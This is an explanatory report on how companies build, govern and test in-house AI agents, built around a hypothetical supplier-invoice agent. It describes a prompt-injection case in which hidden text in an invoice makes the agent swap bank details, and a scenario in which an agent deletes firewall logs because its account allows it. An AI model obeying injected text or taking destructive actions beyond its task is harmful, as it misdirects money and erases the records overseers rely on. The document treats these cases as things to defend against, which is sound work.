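# Safety practices inside companies that build their own AI agents

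## What a company takes on when it builds its own AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. An agent can find an invoice, compare it with the accounts and pay it, rather than just explain how to pay it as a chatbot would. Companies buy some agents as finished products and write others themselves, often for their own staff. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that employees were the main users of about half the deployed agents surveyed.

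An in-house agent is built by a company's own staff, who put together its instructions, tools and permissions, usually around a model bought from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When a company buys a finished product instead, the vendor does much of the testing, limits what the software can do, and helps when something breaks. A company that builds its own agent has to do that work itself.

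### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent vary, but lists of its parts are similar. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists parts including a model, instructions, memory, tools, controls and logging.

The model takes in text and produces text. The instructions, which developers call the system prompt, set out the agent's job and its rules in plain language. Tools let the agent send requests, known as tool calls, to other systems, for example to query a database or make a payment. In a typical design, the program sends the model its instructions, the task and any information gathered so far. The model replies with a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

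The software around the model accesses the accounts; the model never does so directly. The software uses credentials (a password or digital key), usually for a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent's permissions are what the surrounding systems allow that account to read or do, and they are separate from the agent's instructions. If a company writes "never change a supplier's bank details" into the instructions, the model will probably comply. But if the service account has no right to edit supplier records, the model can't change those details even if it ignores the instruction. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding systems to limits that exist only in the prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. It also recommends least privilege, which is giving an agent only the access its task needs.

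Memory is information the agent keeps for later use, sometimes across many sessions. It helps the agent remember, for example, that a supplier always bills in dollars, but it is risky because it can also include confidential data or text that an attacker planted. Logs record what happened, and an audit log does so well enough for someone to reconstruct the agent's actions.

### Four cases, from bought to unapproved

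Control over these parts depends on how the company came by the agent.

| Case | Who can change the instructions | Who can change the permissions | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought agent | The vendor; the customer adjusts settings | The customer, within the options the vendor offers | The vendor |
| Agent configured on a vendor's platform | The customer, on top of prompts the vendor wrote | The customer, using the vendor's connectors and access controls | The customer, from the vendor's catalogue |
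| Agent coded in-house around a bought model | The company's developers | The company's developers and the owners of the connected systems | The company picks the model; the model's developer trains it |
| Agent an employee builds without approval | The employee | The employee, up to the limits of their own accounts | The employee, or the vendor of whatever tool they used |

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, divides accountability more finely, by type of prompt. The developer is accountable for the system prompt of an application that a customer buys, and the customer is accountable for the system prompt of anything it builds on a platform. The platform provider is accountable for the prompts that plan an agent's steps and call its tools, unless the customer runs the infrastructure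 itself. The model provider is accountable only for the safety prompts built into the model. A company that codes its own agent may still rent the model, but it alone is responsible for the planning and tool-calling prompts its developers wrote.

CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its summary table marks the customer's part of the application, information and platform layers as "shared" on both kinds of platform it covers. Vendors' own documents give examples of this sharing. Cloudera switches on login checks and deny-by-default access rules in its Agent Studio, and runs customers' tool code in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which actions cannot reach live systems. Google secures the infrastructure and platform under its agent product and gives customers controls for protecting their own data, code and models. Neither vendor can know whether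 a given customer's agent should be able to pay a supplier.

Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products, which demand the least expertise and responsibility from the customer. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning is sound within limits. A company that builds its own agent can inspect every part of it except the inside of the model. IMDA counts an outside party's agent as a separate risk factor, since the customer may see little of how the agent works or what it does with data.

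A company needs people to use that advantage. In IMDA's terms, a company that develops and deploys its own agent is both system provider and deployer, so it has to divide between departments the responsibilities that a contract would divide between two firms. The two most important roles are the business owner, a named manager who answers for the agent's purpose and results, and the platform team, the engineers who supply the models, connections and controls on which the company's agents run. CoSAI counts such internal infrastructure teams among platform providers. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, splits the work on its report-drafting agent further. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, an internal AI group builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check each draft.

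None of that exists for an agent that an employee builds without approval. Such an agent is a form of shadow AI, which means AI tools or agents that staff use or build without the company's consent. The employee controls the agent's instructions and can let it use their own login, in which case other systems may record its actions as the employee's. The company carries the risk even if it doesn't know the agent exists. CoSAI makes the organisation accountable for detecting shadow AI. It also calls for criteria to decide when such a tool has become a company application, based on how much people use it, how sensitive its data is and how far the business depends on it.

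### One invoice, from mailbox to payment

At a hypothetical manufacturer, the finance department has an in-house agent that reads each supplier invoice, checks it against the ledger and schedules the payment. The head of accounts payable is the agent's business owner. A bearings supplier emails a PDF invoice for €4,800.

Before that email, the developers test the agent in a sandbox with a copy of the ledger and a dummy payment system. They feed it old invoices whose correct treatment they already know, along with duplicates and bad scans. IMDA suggests checking that an agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs, and that it goes to a human when its procedure requires one. Testers should also try to get the agent to do things it is not supposed to be able to do, such as changing a supplier's bank account.

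When the PDF arrives, the agent's service account limits what it can do. The account can read one dedicated mailbox, look up suppliers and purchase orders in the ledger, and submit a payment request. It cannot edit supplier records or release money. The payment system also has an allow-list, a list of permitted systems, data and actions that is enforced from outside the agent. This one restricts payments to accounts already on file for registered suppliers. The agent looks up the supplier, finds the purchase order, sees that the warehouse has booked in the bearings, and submits a request for €4,800.

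A company can go further by withholding sensitive data from the agent. Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm in Hong Kong that IMDA profiles, runs a payroll agent that never receives bank details or salary figures. The agent works with reference codes, and secure hardware checks each action against limits that the human resources director sets before each monthly run, including a ceiling on the total transfer. Terminal 3 is using its own kind of product here, but the design carries over easily. The invoice agent could submit a supplier number, and the payment system could look up the account number.

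The next safeguard is human approval, which means a person must consent to the agent's action before it takes effect. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should require approval. An accounts clerk sees the supplier, the amount, the matching purchase order and any warning, then approves or rejects the payment. If no clerk is available, the payment waits.

The company logs the agent's work throughout. CoSAI's list of what to record includes each tool call with its parameters, every human override and every attempt to cross a boundary. For the bearings invoice, the company can later see which purchase order the agent matched and who approved the payment. The agent should have no way to alter the log, as recommended in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada,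 New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Incident response begins if the supplier calls two weeks later to say it hasn't been paid. Somebody has to suspend the service account, try to recall the payment, search the log for other misdirected payments, and restore an earlier version of the agent if a recent change caused the fault. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action or advice caused harm or unauthorised access. This includes a misdirected payment but not one that the clerk stops, though the company should not ignore a stopped payment either.

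When a company buys a finished product, the seller has already made many of these decisions. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for invoices, matches vendors against a registered list, and shows drafts to a supervisor for review. The agent handles at most 100 emails a day, with PDFs of no more than ten pages. Microsoft tells customers always to review drafts before approval. The manufacturer's developers have to decide for themselves whether to set each equivalent limit and what it should be.

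### Mistakes and prompt injection

The invoice agent can fail in two basic ways, with or without an attacker.

An agent can make harmful mistakes without anyone acting maliciously. A German supplier might write €4,800 as "4.800", and the model might read it as €4.80. Or a supplier might resend an unpaid invoice under a new number, and the agent might pay both. IMDA's examples of tool errors include calling the wrong tool and calling the right tool with the wrong input. It also warns that an error in one step can grow in later ones. For example, a wrong figure in the ledger distorts the next cash forecast. Testing reduces such mistakes but doesn't rule them out. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical, so an agent that handled a test invoice correctly ten times may still get it wrong the eleventh time.

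In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, gives an example that fits the invoice agent. An attacker hides text in a legitimate-looking invoice, and the text causes the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The hidden text could be white on a white page, so that a clerk wouldn't see it but the software would still extract it.

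The weakness exists because a language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's PDF as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next piece. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the PDF as untrusted or training the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely. He advises companies to limit what a successful attack could achieve and to keep language models out of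 systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

He also passes on the design rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Suppliers have no right to schedule payments to themselves, so an invoice agent that has just read a supplier's PDF shouldn't have that right either, but the company built the agent to schedule payments. One solution is to have one component read the invoice and pass on a supplier number, an amount and a purchase order number. Ordinary code then checks whether those fields match the ledger, and a human approves the payment. Hidden text could still corrupt the amount, but it could no longer supply a new bank account.

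Different controls catch different failures. The allow-list of accounts stops the swapped bank details but not a duplicate invoice from a real supplier. Matching against purchase orders catches the duplicate if the order is already closed. A clerk might catch either, though *A2AS* casts doubt on whether staff can verify every invoice detail at scale. All of these controls depend on the agent having narrow permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. If the invoice agent could edit supplier records, an attacker could use it to add an account to the allow-list.

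### Written down, enforced, tested

Maturity is how far a practice is written down, technically enforced and tested. For example, two companies can both report that they require human approval for payments when one has only a sentence in a policy and the other has a payment system that blocks unapproved requests and that staff have tested by trying to get around it.

Maturity levels for security predate AI agents. NIST's *Security Maturity Levels*, from a now archived review programme at the US standards agency, set out five levels: policy, procedures, implementation, test and integration. Policy and procedures are both written documents. Implementation meant that people applied a control consistently. For agents, it makes sense to read this more strictly and require that software apply the control whether or not anyone remembers to. Integration meant that security had become part of the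 organisation's culture, which is hard to judge from outside.

One rule for the invoice agent is that a clerk must approve every payment. The rule is written down once it is in the finance policy with a name beside it. Copying it into the agent's instructions does not enforce it, since the model may fail to follow them. The company enforces the rule when the payment system rejects every request that lacks a clerk's approval, including requests from the agent's service account. The company has tested the rule once someone has tried submitting a payment without approval, reusing an old approval, and changing the amount after the clerk signed off, and has kept the results.

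Other practices go through the same stages less neatly. A logging rule becomes an automatic record that the agent cannot edit, and the company tests it by checking whether someone who wasn't there can reconstruct a payment from it. Incident response is hard to enforce fully because much of it is people phoning each other. The company can still build a switch that suspends the service account and hold a drill to see whether the person on duty can find it.

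NIST gave no score to a control without a policy behind it. Although this seems harsh on a payment block that works, an engineer who finds an unexplained block in the code may well remove it, and nobody will have a document to cite in objecting.

The company also has to repeat its tests, because a new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can change how the agent behaves. CoSAI bases the frequency on the agent's autonomy, rated from 0 to 5. An agent that acts only after approval, like this one, is at level 2, where CoSAI asks for quarterly tests of the ways a human can override it. If the manufacturer later lets the agent pay routine invoices alone and brings in a clerk only for exceptions, the agent moves to level 4, and the shutdown switch needs testing every month or after each deployment.

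## Who is responsible under law, regulation and published guidance

Laws and official guidance set out what companies should do about their agents, so they are not evidence of what companies do in practice. Much of what governments have published about agents is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but companies don't have to meet its most demanding requirements until December 2027.

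### Provider and deployer at once

The AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both provider and deployer without selling anything.

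A company's internal tool probably counts as "under its own name", because lawmakers would have had little reason to mention own use if they meant only branded products.

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents broadly, as systems that take in information and act on it. The Commission has confirmed that the Act covers agents, according to *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA.

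A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is still responsible for the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes the duties of the general-purpose model's developer from those of the agent's provider and deployer. If a manufacturer builds an agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, the model's developer is responsible for the model but not for the agent.

The two roles matter most for high-risk systems. As provider, the company has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, make sure it is accurate and secure enough, and keep monitoring it after launch. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, the provider does this check itself, so nobody outside the company has to examine the agent before it is used. As deployer, the company has to assign competent people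 to oversee the agent and tell people when it uses AI in decisions about them.

### Which internal uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and some of them are common inside ordinary companies. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples. Data Protection Report's legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says an organisation might create agents for high-risk purposes such as sifting CVs or managing performance.

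Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the manufacturer's invoice agent. They could apply if the head of accounts payable also used the agent to rate the clerks' work.

Data Protection Report quotes the Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A CV-sifting agent is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

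Skadden describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A company may be able to use it by giving its agent a narrower job. An agent that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks candidates almost certainly wouldn't, partly because the exception never covers systems that profile people. A company that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before it puts the system into service, and authorities can ask to see it.

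A disclaimer is not enough either. The Commission looks at a system's intended use, and Skadden notes that it may infer this from promotional material and technical documentation even where a contract forbids high-risk uses. By the same logic, a line in the staff handbook saying "not for hiring decisions" wouldn't help much if the agent's instructions included scoring applicants. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's approach extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the job between several agents.

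These readings come from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably follow the guidelines anyway.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU's reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

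National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment to the EU AI Act as a general pause. The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. One bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and applies equally to in-house and purchased agents.

Companies must also support AI literacy among the staff who operate and use their systems. An amendment to Article 4 relaxed this duty, so companies must take measures such as training but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company could comply even if the clerk who approves an agent's payments doesn't understand the agent.

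The amendment keeps an exemption for older systems. A hiring agent that a private company puts into service before 2 December 2027 is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives companies an incentive to launch early and then leave the design alone. The exemption may not protect in-house agents for long, since their developers often want to change the model or add tools, and either could count as a significant change.

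The amendment also makes it possible to fine companies under Article 25(4) of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will give. A company that plans to build a hiring agent should negotiate this before it buys the parts, while it still has some leverage.

### What official guidance asks for

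For agents outside the high-risk list, most of the detailed official advice is voluntary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released with allied agencies on 1 May, is advice only. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials.
- **Design and configuration:** the company sets the agent up badly, for example by checking its permissions once at start-up and never again.
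- **Behaviour:** the agent does something its builders didn't intend. In one scenario, a user outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its account is able to.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools, as when one agent makes up an answer and the next treats it as fact.
- **Accountability:** several agents share a task such as approving payments, and nobody can work out afterwards which one caused an error.

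The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address some of their advice to developers, some to vendors and some to operators. A company with an in-house agent is both developer and operator, so nearly all of the advice applies to it.

The agencies want companies to repeat their sandbox trials and staged attacks with different tools, models and levels of autonomy. They also concede that existing security tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A company should therefore treat a passed test as weak evidence of safety and rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

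Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and an entry in a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the register. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and systems should check the agent's rights at every request. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

Companies should monitor an agent's inputs, outputs and internal steps, and any change to its permissions. They should write and rehearse a procedure for containing a compromised agent. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned ways to interrupt or halt agents where necessary.

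The advice on responsibility is much shorter. The agencies say companies should state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and should clearly assign responsibility for errors. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. Beyond that, the agencies leave each company to decide who does what.

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that schedules payments. But in the same document, they also give advice on human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took part in them. A sensible reading is that an agent may prepare a payment but not release it, which is how the invoice agent already works.

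Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary too. It recommends that companies limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. It is more useful here than the joint guidance because it also covers how to divide duties between departments.

In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project in February 2026 on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to agents, so that a company can tell which agent acted and on whose authority. NIST's standards don't bind private companies by themselves, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) includes NIST's agent standards work among the reasons to expect more compliance demands, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced their risks.

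Few of these texts settle who may stop an agent. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when they may do so, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

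### Named managers in financial firms

Financial supervisors are more demanding because they expect firms to name the people responsible. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms to make named senior managers responsible for particular areas. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against the manager responsible for that area if it can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

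Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is similar. APRA, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, runs it jointly with the securities regulator, ASIC. Accountable persons must act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches. Those who don't can lose deferred pay, and the regulators can disqualify them from holding such posts.

Neither regime is specific to AI. If a bank builds an invoice agent, the manager who already answers for that part of the business is normally responsible for it. One advantage over AI-specific rules is that nobody first has to decide whether the software counts as an agent. The manufacturer is not a financial firm, so neither regime applies to it, but it has copied the basic idea by making the head of accounts payable the agent's business owner.

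### Dividing the work inside the company

A company can't assign duties for an agent it doesn't know about. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts. Almost all of them wanted to start with a register showing which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are active. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and ten interviews can't show how common such registers are. Still, a company with more than a few agents would probably need one.

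For the manufacturer's invoice agent, a reasonable division of duties looks like this:

| Who | Duties | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner (head of accounts payable) | Decides what the agent may do, accepts the remaining risk, answers for mistakes | The power to refuse a launch or shut the agent down |
| Development team | Writes the instructions, tests the agent on old invoices, fixes faults | Realistic test data and records of failures |
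| Platform team | Supplies the model connection, service account, allow-list and logs | The power to block an agent that has no owner or exceeds its permissions |
| Security | Attacks the agent before launch, watches for prompt injection, leads the response to a compromise | The power to suspend the service account at any hour |
| Risk or audit | Checks that the controls work and that payments match approvals | Direct access to the logs and a manager outside finance |
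| Accounts clerk who runs the agent | Compares each payment with its purchase order, rejects doubtful ones, reports odd behaviour | The invoice, the order, enough time, and no penalty for saying no |

A small company will have to combine some of these roles, but it should still separate building the agent from checking it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. For example, if the invoice agent's model matches an invoice to an order, asking the same model to confirm the match adds little protection.

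The clerk, the platform team and security should all be able to suspend the invoice agent without asking anyone. Perez uses the example of an escalator, which anyone may stop because the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. The invoice agent is also generally safe to stop, since doing so by mistake only delays some payments. Restarting it is riskier because the fault may still be there, so it should require the business owner's consent after someone has found the cause.

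### Whether responsibility should follow control

Suppose the clerk is on holiday, and approval requests go to the platform engineer on call. The engineer receives a request to pay €48,000. The screen shows the amount and a supplier number, but the engineer has no access to the ledger. The engineer approves the payment, which turns out to be for goods that never arrived.

Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that people should be responsible for an outcome only to the extent that they could control it. Control takes authority, access to information, the right tools and enough time. If the engineer lacked any of these, the company should either supply it or move the responsibility to someone who has all four. Jarmak considers it a mistake to blame whoever approved the action or happened to be on call, as organisations often do. Amazon similarly blamed "user error" for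 an incident involving one of its own agents.

The claim that responsibility requires control is convincing for blame, since it is unfair to discipline someone for an error they had no way to detect, but it does not hold for every kind of responsibility. If the agent sends the bearings supplier's €4,800 to the wrong account, the manufacturer still owes the supplier the money, even if no employee could have prevented the mistake.

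Whether control requires all four things is less clear. The engineer couldn't tell a good payment from a bad one, but could still have rejected the request. If it was the only request that night, the engineer could have written "I can't check this" and left it until morning with little harm. In that case the engineer is at fault for approving something without being able to judge it, though not for failing to notice that the goods were missing. If 200 requests came in every night, or if managers reprimanded engineers for late payments, the engineer would be able to refuse in theory but not in practice.

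The company can test whether the engineer really lacked control. Jarmak recommends testing a person's powers with the login they actually use, not an administrator's. Here that would mean logging in as the engineer, trying to open the purchase order and stop the payment, and timing how long it takes before the bank releases the money.

Whoever decided to send finance approvals to an engineer who couldn't see the ledger is a better candidate for blame than the engineer. But shifting responsibility this way is difficult, because control over an agent may be spread across so many people that nobody has much of it. Holding people responsible only for what they control also gives managers a reason never to ask for the logs or the power to intervene. Managers should therefore also answer for control that they could have had and chose not to take.

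Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for the argument is limited. It consists of a conceptual paper and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. Neither shows that companies have fewer incidents when they assign responsibility this way.

The opposing view is that one named person must be accountable for the agent, however the company divides the work. When six teams share an agent, each can blame another. A supplier with a missing payment needs one person to call, and a manager who expects to be held accountable for mistakes has a reason to pay for better controls. The British and Australian financial regimes rest on similar reasoning.

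DeBardeleben partly agrees with a version of this view that applies to whole companies, which is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable, so perhaps regulators need only hold the company that deploys an agent responsible. But DeBardeleben objects that liability doesn't prevent harm unless the company turns it into limits and records before the agent acts, because otherwise it only matters after the money is lost.

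A single named owner is the better rule, as long as the owner has the powers in the table. Without them, the company only shifts unfair blame to someone more senior. Even Jarmak warns against spreading responsibility so widely that nobody owns an action they could have stopped. When the €48,000 goes missing, the head of accounts payable should have to explain it to the board and get the problem fixed, even if a developer caused it. Discipline, however, should depend on how much control each person had. The engineer should be treated fairly leniently, but the head of accounts payable should not be if they knew the clerk would be away and didn't arrange cover by someone who could read the ledger.

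## How development teams build and test agents for their own staff

The fullest evidence on how teams build and test agents comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main figures come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Most of the figures cover both agents that serve a company's own staff and agents that serve customers.

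### What teams reported in 2025

Every survey question was optional, so some figures rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are the main users | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 27 to 29 survey answers |
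| The team custom-built the software that runs the agent | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 | Interviews |

The 74% comes from 31 answers, so even in a random sample the true share could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks, an online course and industry events about agents. Most of the interviewed teams work in the Americas. The researchers looked for successful deployments, so the study has little on agents that companies tried and abandoned. They also relied on what developers told them and did not audit the systems. Ordinary companies probably test less than the teams in the study, since Pan and colleagues present the results as a picture of leading practice, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

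In the 17 custom-built cases, teams wrote their own software to call the model and run its tools instead of using an outside framework such as LangChain. The number doesn't measure how many companies build agents rather than buy them. In the survey, 61% of teams did use a framework, so the share that uses one depends heavily on who was asked. The interviewed teams gave three reasons for writing their own software: they needed to connect the agent to internal systems, the basic loop is simple to program, and some companies' security policies ban certain outside libraries.

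Five of the 20 interviewed teams built agents for internal users. The other 15 served outside business customers, so the interviews cover vendors more than companies like the manufacturer with its invoice agent.

The agents were mostly simple. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 fixed the order of the work in advance. One team's insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks, and the model can vary its steps only within each stage. In the survey, 47% of agents took fewer than five steps before a person stepped in, so the invoice agent, with about five, would be average.

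The 74% for human checking covers both expert review of the agent's answers during development and checks by users before they act on an answer. For example, an engineer might read an agent's diagnosis of a system failure and then decide what to do. Only the expert review tests the agent before release. A company that relies on user checks is using its staff to find errors that testers could have found earlier.

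### Correctness before security

When Pan and colleagues asked teams to rank their difficulties, 38% put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Only one of the 29 teams that answered (3%) put transparency and governance first. In interviews, developers said they prioritized correct output and secured their agents mainly by restricting what the agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access to data. Three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments. One put its own layer of software between the agent and the live systems, and another gave the agent the same access rights as the person using it.

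This order makes some sense, because a company won't deploy an agent that gives bad answers and so never needs to secure it. Also, an agent that can only read the ledger can't corrupt it, however badly the agent performs.

Teams also told Pan and colleagues that they release agents internally first because mistakes do less harm there and experts are close at hand. If an internal agent gives a wrong sales figure, an analyst may correct it before it leaves the company, whereas a customer given the same figure may act on it or complain.

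Releasing an agent only to employees reduces the harm from wrong answers but does little to prevent leaks of confidential data. An employee who asks an agent about the travel budget should not receive a colleague's salary, even though both work for the company. Outsiders can also influence an internal agent. Suppliers can't log in to the invoice agent, but they can send it a PDF with hidden instructions. Read-only access stops the agent from changing records, but it can still disclose them, especially if it can also send messages or open web pages.

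The team that copied its users' access rights told Pan and colleagues that agents could get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Other teams relied on contracts that bar the model's provider from training on their data. These contracts are worth having, but they don't prevent an agent from showing data to the wrong employee.

The survey doesn't show how many of the agents with confidential data were internal. A reasonable rule is that an internal release is a safer first step if every user is already allowed to see everything the agent can read. Otherwise, the team should fix the agent's access before the pilot begins.

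### Whether agents now run longer unattended

Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The 2026 data mostly measure running time instead of steps, so they can't show directly whether the 68% figure has changed.

Agents are running for longer among the heaviest users. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the longest 0.1% of work stretches in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

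OpenAI's staff show a similar gap. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the median employee had the company's Codex agent running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents running at once, and it had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. OpenAI's staff are not typical users. The figures are also total hours, so an agent that a person corrected every ten minutes would count the same as one left alone.

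People still step in often when work gets difficult. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 588 tasks in which participants recalled a significant difficulty. A person got the work moving again in 76% of them, and the agent recovered by itself in 23%. People mostly added information or worked out what had gone wrong, and took over the task in only 0.7% of cases. *Atria Dawn* cites an OpenAI report that over half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

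Ordinary companies seem more cautious. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies from 0 to 5 by the most autonomous practice they used in production. Seven were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as code review or log analysis, and people or automated tests checked the output before it went further.

The longest agent runs are getting longer, but there is little sign that most companies let their agents run unattended for hours. Those that do will need different tests, because good results on short tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will do on long ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will finish about 90% of 10-step tasks correctly but only about 37% of 100-step tasks. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so the drop is usually less steep.

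### Testing an agent step by step

No single source describes the whole procedure, but most of it can be pieced together from the interviews by Pan and colleagues, Jarmak's review of coding-agent practice, and *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), which describes an agent that answers OpenAI employees' questions about company data.

Experts first write test cases. At the manufacturer, accounts clerks might choose 200 invoices, including credit notes, part deliveries and invoices in dollars, and write down what should happen to each one. They should do this before they see the agent's answers, which could influence theirs. OpenAI's experts write a database query by hand for each test question. The test system runs the agent's query and the expert's, then compares the results.

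Writing test cases is slow, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data. Teams commonly started with a small set of questions and approved answers, then added real user requests after an expert had reviewed them. Past failures, including incidents at other companies, are also good material for test cases.

The team then runs each case several times, because an agent may not give the same answer twice. Jarmak points out that repeated runs can show both whether the agent ever succeeds and whether it always does. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care only whether the agent ever succeeds, but the manufacturer needs it to succeed every time because it gets one attempt at each invoice. An agent that handles a particular invoice correctly 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

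Teams can use ordinary code to check test results such as a supplier number or an amount. When an answer can be correct in several forms, they often use a second model to grade it. OpenAI does this because two differently written queries can both be correct, and an extra column in the results may not matter.

The grader needs testing too. Jarmak recommends having people label a set of answers first and then comparing the grader's marks with theirs. A high rate of agreement can hide how many bad answers the grader misses. In one of Jarmak's examples, the grader matches the reference labels on 90 of 100 answers, passing 85 and failing five. Of the other ten, it passes five that are labeled as failures and fails five that are labeled as passes. The grader therefore catches only five of the ten answers labeled as failures.

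Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each side passes 90% of the answers, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

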